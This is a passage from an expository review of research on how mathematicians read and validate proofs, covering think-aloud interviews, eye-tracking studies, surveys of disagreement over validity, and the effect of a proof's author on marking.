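(2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 4(k² + k) + 1,

so an odd square always leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, never 3. Since n is odd, it cannot be a square. Weber called something a sub-proof if it would pass as a valid proof once someone had tidied up the wording.

At step 3, the same mathematician was less thorough. "I guess that's a fact", Mathematician A said, and asked how else two numbers could multiply to give remainder 3. A proof would check each case. Both divisors are odd, so each leaves remainder 1 or 3. Two 1s multiply to 1, and two 3s multiply to 9, which also leaves remainder 1, so one divisor must leave remainder 1 and the other 3. Weber found no sign that Mathematician A had worked through these cases, and classed the reasoning as an informal justification, the most common kind,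 with more than twice as many instances as the sub-proofs. The missing arithmetic takes a few seconds, and Mathematician A could almost certainly have done it.

Mathematician D did not understand step 2, a formula with a summation sign in the original, and tried it on the number 8. The factor pairs are 1 and 8, and 2 and 4, and they add up to 15, as they should. Working through the example, Mathematician D saw why the step worked. The two numbers in each pair multiply to 8, so one must be below √8 and the other above. The argument does not depend on the number being 8, and Weber counts it as a generic proof, a general argument carried out on one example.

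The argument does not cover 8, which leaves remainder 0 on division by 4, but 8 was still a fair test because the pairing works whenever n is not a square. Mathematician D would have had more trouble with 9, where 3 pairs with itself. The formula then gives 1 + 9 = 10 for the sum of the divisors, but the correct sum is 13.

Other mathematicians relied on examples without giving a general reason. Mathematician H checked step 1, for which Mathematician A had constructed a sub-proof, by squaring 5, 6, 7 and 8. The squares left remainders of 1, 0, 1 and 0 when divided by 4. Mathematician H guessed that every square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, tried 24 as well, and moved on.

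The claim in argument (g) is that every positive whole number is a power of 2 multiplied by an odd number. Mathematician E looked for an exception, trying 1, 2, 4 and 8, then 3 and 5, then 6. Mathematician E later explained starting with powers of 2 because the claim was about them, then trying other numbers, which turned out to be odd, and then even numbers that are not powers of 2. None was an exception, and Mathematician E decided that the claim "sounds reasonable". Mathematician E did not mention the very short proof, which is to keep halving the number until the result is odd.

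A later step in the same argument is the claim that if a is even, then 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8. Mathematician E tried a = 2, got 3² + 1 = 10, and said "that seems fine". The claim is true, because 3² = 9 leaves remainder 1 on division by 8, so every power of 9 does too, and adding 1 gives 2. But the one calculation was weak evidence for it. The calculation would also have fit the claim that the remainder is 10 on division by 16, which is false because 3⁴ + 1 = 82 leaves remainder 2. The rest of the argument depends on this step to count how many times 2 divides 3ⁿ − 1.

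The mathematicians accepted 199 assertions and constructed a recognisable sub-proof aloud for 15 of them. Rav had suggested that a reader who cannot see why a step holds will break it down into a deductive sub-proof, but Inglis and Alcock point out that Weber's participants did not always do so. They add that these readers apparently did not always try to work out the author's warrant either, since any reason for believing a step was enough to accept it. But a reader who wants to reject a step because its warrant is false would presumably need to know which warrant the author had in mind.

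### Disagreement over "3 divides n"

The mathematicians disagreed most about (c), even though all eight saw how to fill its gap with Euclid's lemma. Five judged the argument invalid, each with some reservations. Two judged it valid, and one would not say.

Mathematician A reasoned that it would be silly to set this exercise to students who already knew the lemma, because there would be nothing left to prove. A concluded that the student had probably not seen the lemma and needed to justify it. A thought the argument "could be salvaged" but would not have given it full credit. Mathematician D called the argument correct, since the lemma is certainly true, but worried that a student could not use a theorem the class had not yet proved. Mathematician F would have accepted the argument from Weber, but wanted to know what the course had covered if a student had written it.

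Weber concludes that the task was underspecified, since nobody had told the mathematicians what a student in this course could take for granted. They distinguished between whether a theorem is true and whether a particular class has good reason to treat it as established, and they could answer only the first question from the page. They therefore disagreed about what the student could assume, but once they had recalled Euclid's lemma, none of them doubted that the step was true.

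None of the mathematicians' verdicts shows whether the student had a reason for line 4. For example, anyone who had been taught the lemma would pass Mathematician F's test, including a student who had forgotten it and just hoped that 3 divides n.

These verdicts also make the students' results a little harder to interpret. Selden and Selden counted accepting (c) as an error, and two of their eight students still accepted it at the end of the interview. Two of Weber's eight mathematicians also accepted it.

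### Why examples were good enough

Weber's participants accepted lines of a proof on much less evidence than an afternoon's search that finds no counterexample. No mathematician would announce that an open conjecture was true because of such a search. The received view, according to *How mathematicians obtain conviction* (Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos), is that mathematicians become certain of a statement through deduction, not by checking cases.

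Weber suggests two explanations. One is that the mathematicians could see how to turn their examples into a proof and did not bother to do it. Raman, an education researcher who interviewed mathematicians, had found that some are fully convinced by an informal argument once they see a way to make it rigorous. This explanation fits Mathematician D's use of 8 very well. Weber finds it harder to apply to mathematicians who noticed a pattern, but it may also fit the printed example, Mathematician H's. The numbers 5, 6, 7 and 8 leave remainders 1, 2, 3 and 0 on division by 4, so they cover every possibility, and the remainder of a square depends only on the remainder of the number squared. Mathematician H's four squares therefore need only one more sentence to be a complete proof by cases. The transcript does not show whether Mathematician H realised this.

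Weber's other explanation is that the mathematicians may have wanted only enough confidence in a line to carry on reading, rather than certainty. In an earlier study, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and Simpson had seen mathematicians use examples to become highly confident of statements in number theory without regarding them as settled. Weber finds this explanation particularly plausible for the two lines that a mathematician accepted after a single example, though the mathematician may already have been fairly sure of the line and wanted only to confirm it.

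It matters which explanation is right, especially for long proofs. If a reader is 99 per cent sure of each of fifty steps, and mistakes in different steps are independent, the chance that all fifty are correct is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. A reader who could prove each step on request would not accumulate doubt in this way, even if they had written nothing down.

Weber did not ask the participants how certain they were, so the study cannot settle the question. But the 33 informal justifications and the 7 generic proofs all appealed to some general reason, and most of them could plausibly have become proofs. The second explanation would then be needed mainly for the 12 acceptances that rested on patterns, failed searches or single examples, plus any of the 10 unclassified ones that were similar. This is reassuring for a short proof in elementary number theory, but it would be less so if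 many of the 122 silent acceptances rested on plausibility alone.

### What the recordings can miss

Eight people from one university are a small sample, and Weber warns that older mathematicians, or those at elite institutions, might behave differently. The choice of number theory probably mattered more. Squaring 7 takes a second, but other fields often have no such quick test. Mathematician H remarked that examples are easier to use in number theory than in topology. Reliance on examples may therefore be much rarer in other fields. It may also be rarer among number theorists, who would have recognised most of these steps at sight.

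The participants also spent no more than twenty minutes on any one argument, whereas checking a research paper can take weeks. With more time, some of the four who got stuck on (e) might have reached a verdict, and Mathematician E might have gone back to the line about 3ᵃ + 1. All eight said that they hope to learn more from reading a proof than whether it is correct, and three said that they are often more interested in its ideas than in its validity.

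The method is also limited because people can report only what they are conscious of, and they may describe their own habits wrongly. One of Weber's participants said that in an unfamiliar field, such as number theory, he or she had to check every step logically because intuition could not be trusted. Yet in the recordings, a group of mathematicians working in an unfamiliar field let most steps pass without comment and accepted some based on a few examples.

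Talking may also change how people read. Inglis and Alcock note that having to speak could use up attention that a difficult proof needs, but could also make people read better than usual. They cite a study of people reading explanations in science textbooks, in which those who understood the text well were more likely to have explained it to themselves as they read. A mathematician who has to keep talking may justify a line they would otherwise have passed over. If so, Weber's 77 reasoned acceptances overstate how often mathematicians stop to work out why a step is true.

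## Eye-tracking studies: where mathematicians look when they check a proof

Eye tracking gives some information about what mathematicians do when they accept a statement without saying why, which Weber's recordings cannot show. A camera, often hidden in a computer monitor, records many times a second where on the screen a person is looking. The reader does not have to describe what they are doing.

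A reader's eyes stop on one spot, typically for 150 to 500 milliseconds, and then jump to another. The stops are called fixations and the jumps saccades. People take in no visual information during a saccade, so the sequence of fixations records what they saw and when. To draw conclusions about thinking, researchers rely on the eye-mind hypothesis, that people doing a demanding task mostly attend to what they are looking at. This is only approximately true, since someone can look out of the window while thinking about a proof. Longer fixations are thought to mean more mental work. In a 1973 experiment that Inglis and Alcock describe, people memorised a list of letters and then checked whether letters on a display were on it. The longer the list, the longer they fixated on each letter.

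### Twelve mathematicians and eighteen students

Inglis and Alcock used eye tracking in 2012 to compare 12 research mathematicians with 18 first-year undergraduates, all at Loughborough University in England. Each participant read six short purported proofs on a screen, with no time limit and no researcher in the room, and judged each one valid or invalid.

Proofs 1 to 4 were the student arguments about multiples of 3, which Weber had labelled (a) to (d). Participants knew that students had written these four, and they read Proofs 5 and 6 as submissions to a popular mathematics journal. Proof 5 was new, and Proof 6 was Weber's argument (f), the incorrect one about primes.

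| Purported proof | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Multiples of 3, by a muddled split into odd and even | 0 | 9 |
| 2. Multiples of 3, by the cases 3k + 1 and 3k + 2 | 7 | 11 |
| 3. Multiples of 3, with the jump to "3 divides n" | 5 | 4 |
| 4. Multiples of 3, assuming the conclusion | 0 | 11 |
| 5. The integral of 1/x | 6 | 11 |
| 6. Primes of the form 4k + 1 (wrong) | 0 | 8 |

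All 12 mathematicians rejected the three proofs with clear mistakes, as had all eight in Weber's study. The students rejected them in 26 of 54 cases, about as often as if they had been guessing.

The mathematicians disagreed about the other three. Five of them rejected Proof 2, although Selden and Selden had called it "The Real Thing". One complained that the writer had most of the ingredients but had not put them in the right order or explained them. The disagreement over Proof 3 resembles that in Weber's study and may also come from uncertainty about what the student could take for granted.

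Proof 5 split the mathematicians six to six. The usual rule for integrating a power of x is

∫xᵏ dx = xᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1) + c,

which fails at k = −1 because the denominator is 0. Proof 5 is an attempt to find the integral in this case by letting k approach −1. In outline, it goes as follows.

1. Adjust the constant so that the integral is y + c′, where y = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1).
2. Write n for 1/(k + 1) and solve for x, which gives x = (1 + y/n)ⁿ.
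3. As k approaches −1, n tends to infinity, and (1 + y/n)ⁿ approaches eʸ "by properties of e".
4. Therefore y approaches ln x, and the integral of 1/x is ln x + c′.

One mathematician asked how eʸ and the logarithm were defined in Proof 5. She said that people usually define the logarithm as this integral, use it to define the exponential function, and only then prove limits like the one in line 3. If Proof 5 does the same, the theorem is true by definition. She guessed that the argument would also work in the other direction, but could not tell what the author was assuming. Another thought the proof "probably valid" but worried about how much calculus the phrase "by properties of e" covered.

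These objections are about what the author may assume. Proof 5 also has gaps that neither mathematician mentioned in the comments Inglis and Alcock quote. Line 3 treats y as fixed while n grows, but y depends on k, so it changes with n. Line 4 assumes that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit, which is not always true. Both steps are correct here for positive x, and an analyst could justify them by standard methods. The six mathematicians who accepted the proof may have justified the steps in their heads, or they may not have noticed that the steps needed justification.

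Inglis and Alcock consider two explanations for the disagreements. Some mathematicians may have spotted problems that others missed, in which case a short conversation would probably have resolved the disagreement. Or the mathematicians may have had different standards for what a valid proof can leave out. Twelve people are too few to decide between these explanations.

### Words and formulae

Selden and Selden had suggested that students concentrate on the algebra in a proof and neglect its logic, and the eye-tracking results support this. The students spent 55 per cent of their time looking at formulae, compared with 45 per cent for the mathematicians. Inglis and Alcock counted as a formula anything typed in LaTeX's mathematics mode, which is a slightly crude test. For example, the crucial line of Proof 3 is "Thus 3 | n", where the vertical bar means "divides", so everything but the first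 word counts as a formula.

The students' fixations on formulae were also longer, averaging 433 milliseconds against the mathematicians' 343, which suggests that they found formulae harder to read. But both groups spent about six minutes on formulae in total. Formulae took up a larger share of the students' time because they spent less time on the words, about five minutes against the mathematicians' seven, judging by the percentages. Much of the logic of a proof is in words like "suppose", "since" and "thus", so Inglis and Alcock think that the students may have spent less time studying how the lines fit together.

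### Looking back at the line above

The mathematicians moved their eyes from one line to another 78.8 times per proof on average, compared with 53.3 times for the students. These jumps made up 23 per cent of the mathematicians' eye movements within a proof and 18 per cent of the students'. Most of the extra jumps were between consecutive lines. The groups did not differ significantly on longer jumps.

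Filling a gap might produce this pattern. A reader who reaches "Thus 3 divides n" finds no reason for it on that line, so they look back at "n·n = 3x", ask what principle leads from one to the other, and return to the conclusion. Inglis and Alcock counted how often people looked from a line in Proof 6 to the one above and back again.

Proof 6 has nine lines and therefore eight transitions between consecutive lines. Inglis and Alcock decided that six of these need a warrant. For example, the step from "there are finitely many such primes" to "we can list them" relies on the unstated principle that any finite collection can be listed. The other two do not need one. One of them, for example, leads to a line that only defines a number. The mathematicians looked back 14.9 more times at the transitions that needed a warrant than at those that did not. For the students, the difference was 5.0.

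Lara Alcock's post on the Oxford University Press blog (2016) describes this back-and-forth movement as characteristic of professional reading, particularly when a proof leaves justifications implicit. The evidence for the part about implicit justifications is weaker than it looks. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.046), and the counts appear to be totals, although there were six transitions of one kind and only two of the other. Suppose a student looks back twice at every transition and a mathematician four times. The student's totals are 12 and 4, a difference of 8, and the mathematician's are 24 and 8, a difference of 16. The larger difference makes the mathematician seem more sensitive to missing warrants, even though neither reader pays them special attention. Averages per transition would have been more informative.

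The mathematicians in this study looked back more, and gap-filling is a natural explanation, but it is less clear that they looked back especially where something was missing. The analysis also leaves out warrants that connect a line to something much earlier, such as the one for the contradiction at the end of Proof 6, which depends on several lines.

Eye movements also cannot show whether a reader filled a gap correctly. Two people may both look from "Thus 3 divides n" to the line above and back, and both may accept the step, even though one is thinking of Euclid's lemma and the other of the false version that leaves out the word "prime". A third reader might know the lemma so well that they never look back. Similarly, someone looking back and forth at the false claim about prime factors in Proof 6 may be thinking of a counterexample or talking themselves into believing the claim.

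### Do mathematicians skim a proof first?

Several of Weber's participants had said they read a proof for its general idea before checking the details, and most mathematicians seem to do the same. Weber and Mejia-Ramos surveyed 118 mathematicians at leading American departments. Of those who responded, 92 per cent agreed that it was "not uncommon" for them to skim a proof in a respected journal for its main ideas before going through it line by line. Large majorities said they also skimmed when refereeing.

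If mathematicians skim first, their eyes should reach the end of a proof early. On average, mathematicians in the 2012 study first looked at the last line after 50 per cent of their reading time, and students after 66 per cent. The results were almost identical for Proof 2 alone, a proof by contradiction with two cases, where an overview might have been especially useful. One mathematician said afterwards that she would typically scan a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements did not match. Inglis and Alcock suggested that mathematicians might be wrong about how they read, since experts in many fields describe their own methods badly.

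Weber and Mejia-Ramos replied in 2013 that the proofs were too short to show how experts read, and that averages could hide skimming. For example, if half the readers reached the last line after 20 per cent of their time and the rest after 80 per cent, the average would be 50 per cent even though half had skimmed. Weber and Mejia-Ramos therefore looked at individual readings, and concluded that half of the mathematicians had read through Proof 5 within the first 30 per cent of their time.

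In *Skimming*, their response in the same issue of the journal, Inglis and Alcock objected that a single early fixation on the last line means very little, because a blink or head movement could cause it. One mathematician's gaze landed on the last line of Proof 5 after 0.6 per cent of the reading time and did not return until 51 per cent. This person had read the proof more or less in order, but an analysis based on first fixations would class them as an extremely fast skimmer. After examining all the fixations, Inglis and Alcock concluded that everyone had taken at least about 30 per cent of their time to read through Proof 5. This seems a good answer to the reanalysis, particularly since stray fixations can only make readers seem to reach the last line earlier than they did. But Inglis and Alcock accepted that mathematicians might read longer proofs differently.

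In *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, Inglis and Alcock (2018) recorded ten mathematicians reading research papers. Each chose a paper in their own field that they had been planning to read, and read it as if preparing to review it for MathSciNet, a database of short reviews of mathematical publications. The papers were 4 to 53 pages long, and the mathematicians spent 17 to 65 minutes on them.

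Inglis and Alcock counted a reading as a skim if the reader's attention, with stray fixations smoothed out, reached the last third of the paper within the first third of the time. None of the ten mathematicians skimmed by this definition. Five read roughly from beginning to end, three did so but then reread some sections, one did not understand the introduction and made little progress after it, and one spent much of the time writing notes. Inglis and Alcock also found no skimming in how the mathematicians read the first self-contained argument in the paper they read.

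According to the notes to the *Line Number by Time fixation plots* from this study, the mathematician with the 53-page paper appeared to skip the proofs, and said afterwards that the aim was to "get an idea of their approach". This sounds very much like reading for an overview, but it did not count as skimming because the mathematician went through the paper in order. It also resembles a kind of reading Greiffenhagen describes, in which researchers look for key passages that might help with their own work.

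Inglis and Alcock calculate that if 92 per cent of mathematicians skimmed on any given occasion, the chance of finding no skims among ten readers would be about one in a hundred billion. But the survey respondents only had to say whether skimming was "not uncommon". Someone who skims one paper in four could reasonably agree with that, and at this rate ten readings without a skim would happen about 6 per cent of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06). The participants also had to page through the paper in order with the cursor keys, which may have discouraged them from jumping ahead. The study is therefore good evidence that mathematicians do not usually begin with a skim, but not that they rarely do.

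Inglis and Alcock suggest that mathematicians may also mean something slower by "skimming". Perhaps they would call the whole reading, which took up to an hour, a skim, and would read line by line only afterwards, or rarely. If so, the survey answers could be accurate, but a mathematician who says they have read a paper may have checked few of its steps.

The ten mathematicians were reading to understand a paper, not to decide whether it was correct. This may not matter much, because in another eye-tracking experiment published in 2018, experts and novices each read one short proof to understand it and another to judge its validity, and the purpose made a negligible difference to how they read. One of the two proofs was the argument about the integral of 1/x. Perhaps understanding a proof already involves checking it, or perhaps instructions do little to change people's reading habits. People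 may also have looked at the same places but been stricter when judging validity, which their eye movements would not show.

### Training students to look for reasons

Mathematicians differ from students in many ways, so comparing the two groups cannot show that looking for reasons makes the eyes move back and forth. A better test is to teach some students to look for reasons and measure the effect. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis did this in three experiments in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*. Their 15-to-20-minute training teaches students to identify the key ideas in each line of a proof and explain the line using earlier lines or what they already know.

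In the first experiment, 76 undergraduates were randomly assigned either to receive this training or to read a passage about the history of right-angled triangles. They then read a proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, and commented on it line by line. This proof is like Proof 6 but is valid, because an odd number that leaves remainder 3 must have a prime factor that also leaves remainder 3. If all its prime factors left remainder 1, their product would too.

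The trained students gave an average of 6.0 explanations that used a definition, theorem or idea not written in the proof, compared with 3.2 for the others. Hodds and colleagues conclude that the trained students inferred about twice as many implicit warrants. The trained students also scored 18.2 out of 28 on a comprehension test, compared with 14.2 for the others. However, the number of false explanations did not differ significantly between the groups.

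The second experiment tracked the eyes of 28 other students as they each read one proof before the training or the history passage and another afterwards. The trained students made more jumps between lines of the second proof, even after allowing for reading time, and understood it better. This is stronger evidence that looking for reasons causes back-and-forth reading than the comparison with mathematicians was.

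The trained students' fixations were also longer, at 301 milliseconds compared with 276, which Hodds and colleagues interpret as deeper engagement. In the 2012 study, longer fixations on formulae suggested that students found them difficult. Either interpretation may be right, but fixation length alone cannot show whether someone is thinking productively or struggling.

The third experiment took place in calculus lectures with 107 first-year students. The benefit was smaller, about 0.4 standard deviations on a test straight after the training, but it was still 0.35 twenty days later. Supplying the explanations for students seems to work less well. Roy, Inglis and Alcock (2017), in *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs*, gave some students proofs with audio commentary and animations that pointed out the logical connections. On an immediate test, these students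 did about as well as those who read an ordinary written proof, but they remembered less later, possibly because they had less need to work out the connections themselves.

These experiments measured how well students understood a proof. Ahmad, Karas and colleagues (2023), in *How Do We Read Formal Claims?*, instead tested whether 34 computing students at the University of Michigan could find mistakes in proofs. The researchers took seven proofs about algorithms from a textbook and planted common mistakes in them, such as a wrong starting case in a proof by induction. For each proof, the students chose from four answers about what, if anything, was wrong.

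The students who did better moved their attention around the screen significantly more. Neither the students' preparation, which Ahmad and colleagues judged by theory courses and a screening question, nor their self-reported experience predicted how well they did. The extra movement fits the earlier finding that mathematicians look back more than students, but the screen also showed the algorithm, a diagram and the possible answers. Some of the better students may have been looking for missing reasons in the proof, while others may just have been carefully comparing it with each answer.

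## Surveys and marking experiments: how far mathematicians agree, and whether the author's name matters

When twelve mathematicians split six to six over a proof about the integral of 1/x, Inglis and Alcock could not tell whether some of them had missed a problem or they disagreed about how much a proof may leave out. A survey can show one argument to a hundred mathematicians, enough to look for patterns in who accepts it. But it mainly collects verdicts, so it loses most of what the recordings captured.

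### One calculus argument

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge a purported proof in undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether it was valid, and applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Mathematicians who had accepted it usually kept to their verdict after being given a reason that others had raised for rejecting it.

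Inglis and colleagues conclude that contemporary mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity. This is a problem for Azzouni, who developed his account of proof to explain why mathematicians agree so well. The surveyed mathematicians disagreed about an argument from calculus, which all mathematicians have studied, so unfamiliar material is unlikely to explain the disagreement. But a survey about one argument cannot show how often mathematicians encounter arguments that divide them this way.

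Either missed errors or different standards could explain the difference in confidence. A reader can reject an argument after finding and rechecking one bad line, but to accept it they have to believe that every line is good, including those they read quickly. A reader who noticed a gap and let it pass might also feel less sure than one who objected to it.

### Typical proofs and unusual ones

Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found much more agreement about ordinary proofs. They asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments qualified as a proof. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2019), in *What do mathematicians mean by proof?*, summarise the results. Over 98 per cent of the mathematicians accepted the two typical textbook proofs. Nobody accepted an argument that offered only evidence from examples, although Weber's participants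 had accepted some single lines on that basis. The mathematicians disagreed about the other two, with 62 per cent accepting a computer-assisted proof and 39 per cent accepting a purely visual one.

Weber and Czocher's respondents regarded the visual and computer-assisted arguments as atypical. They knew that many other mathematicians might disagree with their verdicts, which they thought depended on context. This suggests that they did not believe they had spotted a mistake that others had missed.

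The two surveys are compatible. Weber and Czocher found a consensus on typical proofs that use standard methods, but two textbook proofs cannot show how far that consensus extends. Introductory textbooks are for students and tend to leave only small gaps. The calculus argument divided people even though it came from a standard subject, so a familiar topic does not guarantee agreement.

### Missed errors or different standards

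People who accepted the calculus argument usually still accepted it after seeing the objection to it. This is the most direct evidence that standards differ, because most of them should have changed their minds if they had only overlooked a flaw. It is not conclusive, because people dislike reversing themselves and they may not have understood the objection. Some may also have missed the problem at first and changed their verdict when they saw it.

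The jump to "3 divides n" in Weber's study is a clearer example. All eight mathematicians could fill the gap, but they disagreed about it because they did not know which theorems the class had already proved. They might have agreed if Weber had told them. Readers can therefore seem to have different standards because they imagine different audiences, or because they want different amounts of detail for the same audience. Clear instructions would help only with the first cause.

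Mathematicians do not seem to miss plain errors in short arguments often. All twenty mathematicians in Weber's study and the eye-tracking study combined rejected the false argument about primes. If one mathematician in seven would miss its error, the chance that all twenty would catch it is (6/7)²⁰, or about 5 per cent, so a miss rate that high is unlikely. But if one in twenty would miss it, the chance is about 36 per cent, so these results do not rule out that rate, which could still matter a great deal in a long paper.

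The difference between pure and applied mathematicians could arise because applied mathematicians need less detail before they call an argument valid, or because they have had less practice at noticing certain kinds of problem.

Mathematicians can also disagree about how rigorous a proof is when the theorem is not in doubt. In *Diversity in proof appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) asked 112 mathematicians, including 47 PhD students, to rate a proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem. The theorem is that if finitely many points in the plane do not all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof comes from *Proofs from the Book*, a collection of proofs its editors consider especially beautiful, and goes roughly as follows.

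1. Consider all the lines that pass through at least two of the points. Among all pairs of such a line and a point not on it, choose a line L and a point P that are as close together as possible. Let Q be the place on L nearest to P.
2. Suppose L contains three or more of the points. Then two of them, A and B, are on the same side of Q, with A between Q and B or at Q itself.
3. A is closer to the line through P and B than P is to L. This contradicts the choice of P and L.

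The printed proof supports line 3, the crucial step, with a diagram instead of a calculation. A reader can fill the gap by looking at the triangle PQB, which has a right angle at Q. Q is closer to the line PB than to P, because PQ does not meet that line at a right angle. Since A is between Q and B, or at Q, it is no further from the line than Q is.

Participants rated how accurately each of twenty adjectives described the proof. Four of these, "careful", "meticulous", "precise" and "rigorous", measured precision, and precision scores varied widely. When Inglis and Aberdein sorted participants into groups with similar ratings, one group of 51 rated the proof as precise on average, and two groups totalling 61 people did not. Inglis and Aberdein did not ask whether the proof was valid, but it would be surprising if many participants had thought it invalid. Research area significantly predicted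 the verdicts on the calculus argument, but not these ratings. However, only about one participant in six worked outside pure mathematics, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Mathematicians seem to agree more when they compare texts than when they judge one text alone. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, had 38 mathematicians compare how well several proofs of the same proposition explained it, and found extremely high agreement. Davies, Alcock and Jones had 29 mathematicians compare short explanations of what mathematicians mean by proof, written by 130 students and 45 mathematicians. The researchers repeatedly split the judges into two random groups and compared the groups' rankings. The typical correlation was 0.68, compared with 0.39 for judges who had not studied mathematics beyond age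 16.

Both of these studies fit a simple explanation of the split verdicts, although neither was about validity. Mathematicians might rank most arguments in roughly the same order but disagree about how good an argument must be to pass. If so, nearly all of them would accept a detailed, correct proof and reject an obviously false one, and they would disagree mainly about arguments in between, such as a correct argument with a large gap.

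Tatton-Brown expects some disagreement like this, because there seems to be no natural point at which a compressed step becomes too compressed to be valid. If one expert finds a new paper perfectly rigorous and another thinks the proof of one lemma is too sketchy, Tatton-Brown doubts that philosophers can say one of them is definitely right. He thinks such disagreement does little harm, because the doubtful expert can keep asking for more detail until the step is convincing or an error appears.

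This is a good way for colleagues to settle whether a theorem is true, but it is less useful for grading. An exam grader usually cannot ask the students for more detail. Missing steps that a student supplies later may establish the theorem, but the grader still has to decide what mark the original text deserved.

Different standards, including different assumptions about the audience, probably explain most of the disagreement about short arguments in familiar subjects. In long or specialised proofs, missed errors could easily matter more.

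### What a split means for marking

Suppose a proportion p of mathematicians would accept an argument, and two mathematicians chosen at random grade it separately. The chance that both accept it is p², and the chance that both reject it is (1 − p)². The chance that they agree is therefore

p² + (1 − p)².

The table applies this formula to an even split and to three of Weber and Czocher's arguments.

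| Argument | Share who accept it | Chance that two graders agree |
|---|---|---|
| An even split | 50% | 50% |
| Visual proof | 39% | 52% |
| Computer-assisted proof | 62% | 53% |
| Typical textbook proof | 98% | 96% |

Although 62 per cent accepted the computer-assisted proof, two graders would agree on it barely more often than if they had tossed coins. Adding graders improves agreement only slowly. If three people grade the proof and the majority decides, the chance of acceptance rises from 62 to 68 per cent, but two such panels would still agree only about 56 per cent of the time. If the graders disagree because they have different standards, a majority vote can at best show which standard is more common. It would probably be more useful to tell all the graders what the author may assume and how much detail the proof needs.

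An average rate of agreement can hide these differences. Two randomly chosen graders would agree on about four of Weber and Czocher's five arguments on average, but they would almost always agree on three and would agree on each of the other two only about half the time. Replacing those two with textbook proofs would raise the average to nearly 100 per cent without changing anyone's standards.

Agreement also does not show that the graders are right. If 98 per cent of graders overlook the same false step, two graders chosen at random will still agree about 96 per cent of the time.

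### The same proof from a colleague or a student

Selden and Selden wrote that a mathematician who validates a proof tries to set its source aside. However, six of Weber's eight participants said they would check a student's proof differently from a mathematician's. Three thought students should have less leeway, and four said they would be more inclined to assume that a dubious statement was wrong if a student had written it.

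Mathematician A assumed that the steps in a colleague's proof were probably correct and felt obliged to work hard to understand and justify each one, but was less inclined to work through anything that seemed odd in a student's proof. Mathematician F usually took a strange step by a student to be nonsense but looked deeper if the author was a mathematician. F was not sure this was fair, but said that giving every student the same benefit of the doubt would mean never finishing the grading.

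This is a sensible way to save time if colleagues' odd steps are usually right and students' usually are not. But it also means that readers can judge the same gap differently depending on who wrote the proof. A reader may spend an hour finding a justification for a colleague's step, but might not make the same effort for a student whose idea is unusual but correct. And a reader who accepts a step only because a colleague wrote it is trusting the author, which Easwaran thinks a proof should make unnecessary.

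Weber's participants were describing their own habits. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, report interviews in which nine mathematicians at one American university read the same texts with different labels. The texts were proofs of three propositions that might appear in an introductory course on proof. One proposition was that there are 100 consecutive integers none of which is prime. Writing 101! for the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 101, the proof uses the numbers

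101! + 2, 101! + 3, …, 101! + 101.

The first is a multiple of 2, the second is a multiple of 3, and so on up to the last, which is a multiple of 101.

The researchers wrote a complete and an incomplete proof of each proposition. The incomplete ones left out small things, such as the definition of a new variable, and all nine mathematicians could follow them. The mathematicians first read the three incomplete proofs, supposedly from a colleague's lectures, and commented on whether they were correct and suitable for teaching. They then reread these proofs, this time presented as a student's work, and marked each out of ten. They also marked the complete proofs, which were presented as a student's work too.

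The mathematicians generally thought the colleague's proofs were good. One said she had read the text assuming it would be correct. Five said the gaps were not much of a problem in a lecture, and one of them would have welcomed such a gap in a textbook because it would make students think about why the step works. When the same proofs came from a student, the mathematicians were more critical and paid more attention to missing details.

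The design makes it hard to tell how much of this was due to the author's name. The mathematicians always read the colleague's version first, so they had had more time to notice the gaps when they read the student's. For the second and third propositions, they also saw the student's complete and incomplete proofs together, which would have made the omissions more obvious. The purpose of the proofs also changed, from a lecturer teaching an idea to a student showing that they understand it. For a fairer test, researchers could tell half of the readers that a colleague wrote the proof and the other half that a student did, and ask everyone the same question about it.

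Purpose and audience may explain much of the difference. According to Davies and colleagues, Weber and Czocher found that mathematicians were less tolerant of a gap in a proof meant to establish a new result rigorously than in a recreational proof in an expository journal. The mathematicians also considered whether the intended reader could fill the gap. Davies and colleagues also summarise 2020 interviews by Kristen Lew and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos, who found that mathematicians expected more rigour from textbook proofs than from students' proofs or lecturers' blackboard proofs. If only the author's status mattered, we would expect them to want about as much rigour from lecturers as from textbook authors.

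Knowing who wrote a proof can also help a grader guess what the author understood. One of the nine mathematicians would have accepted the incomplete proof about consecutive integers from a student taking real analysis, but found it less convincing from a student in an introductory proof course. She presumably thought the more advanced student was more likely to know the missing steps. That is a reasonable guess about the students, though the written proof would have the same gaps in either case.

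### How many marks a gap costs

An earlier analysis of the same interviews, published by Miller, Infante and Weber in 2018, concentrated on the marks. As Davies and colleagues describe it, the mathematicians often gave full marks to a proof by an instructor, but gave different scores to the same proof when a student had supposedly written it. All nine could follow the arguments, and much of what they said about marks concerned what students should have to write down, so the different scores do not show that they disagreed about the mathematics.

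They disagreed on this. One would deduct heavily for a proof that was just a series of equations, and might take about 10 per cent off a correct proof that could be more elegant or streamlined. Another was happy with serious gaps in an advanced course if the student had the right concept and was going in the right direction, but wanted "crystal-clear arguments" in an introductory proof course. A third marked more strictly as the semester went on.

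Three of the mathematicians would be more lenient in an exam than on homework, because students have less time. One gave full marks to the incomplete proof of the first proposition but said she might object to the gap in homework or a take-home exam. Graders may mark the same gap differently depending on the setting, so a mark is hard to interpret without knowing what the grader expected.

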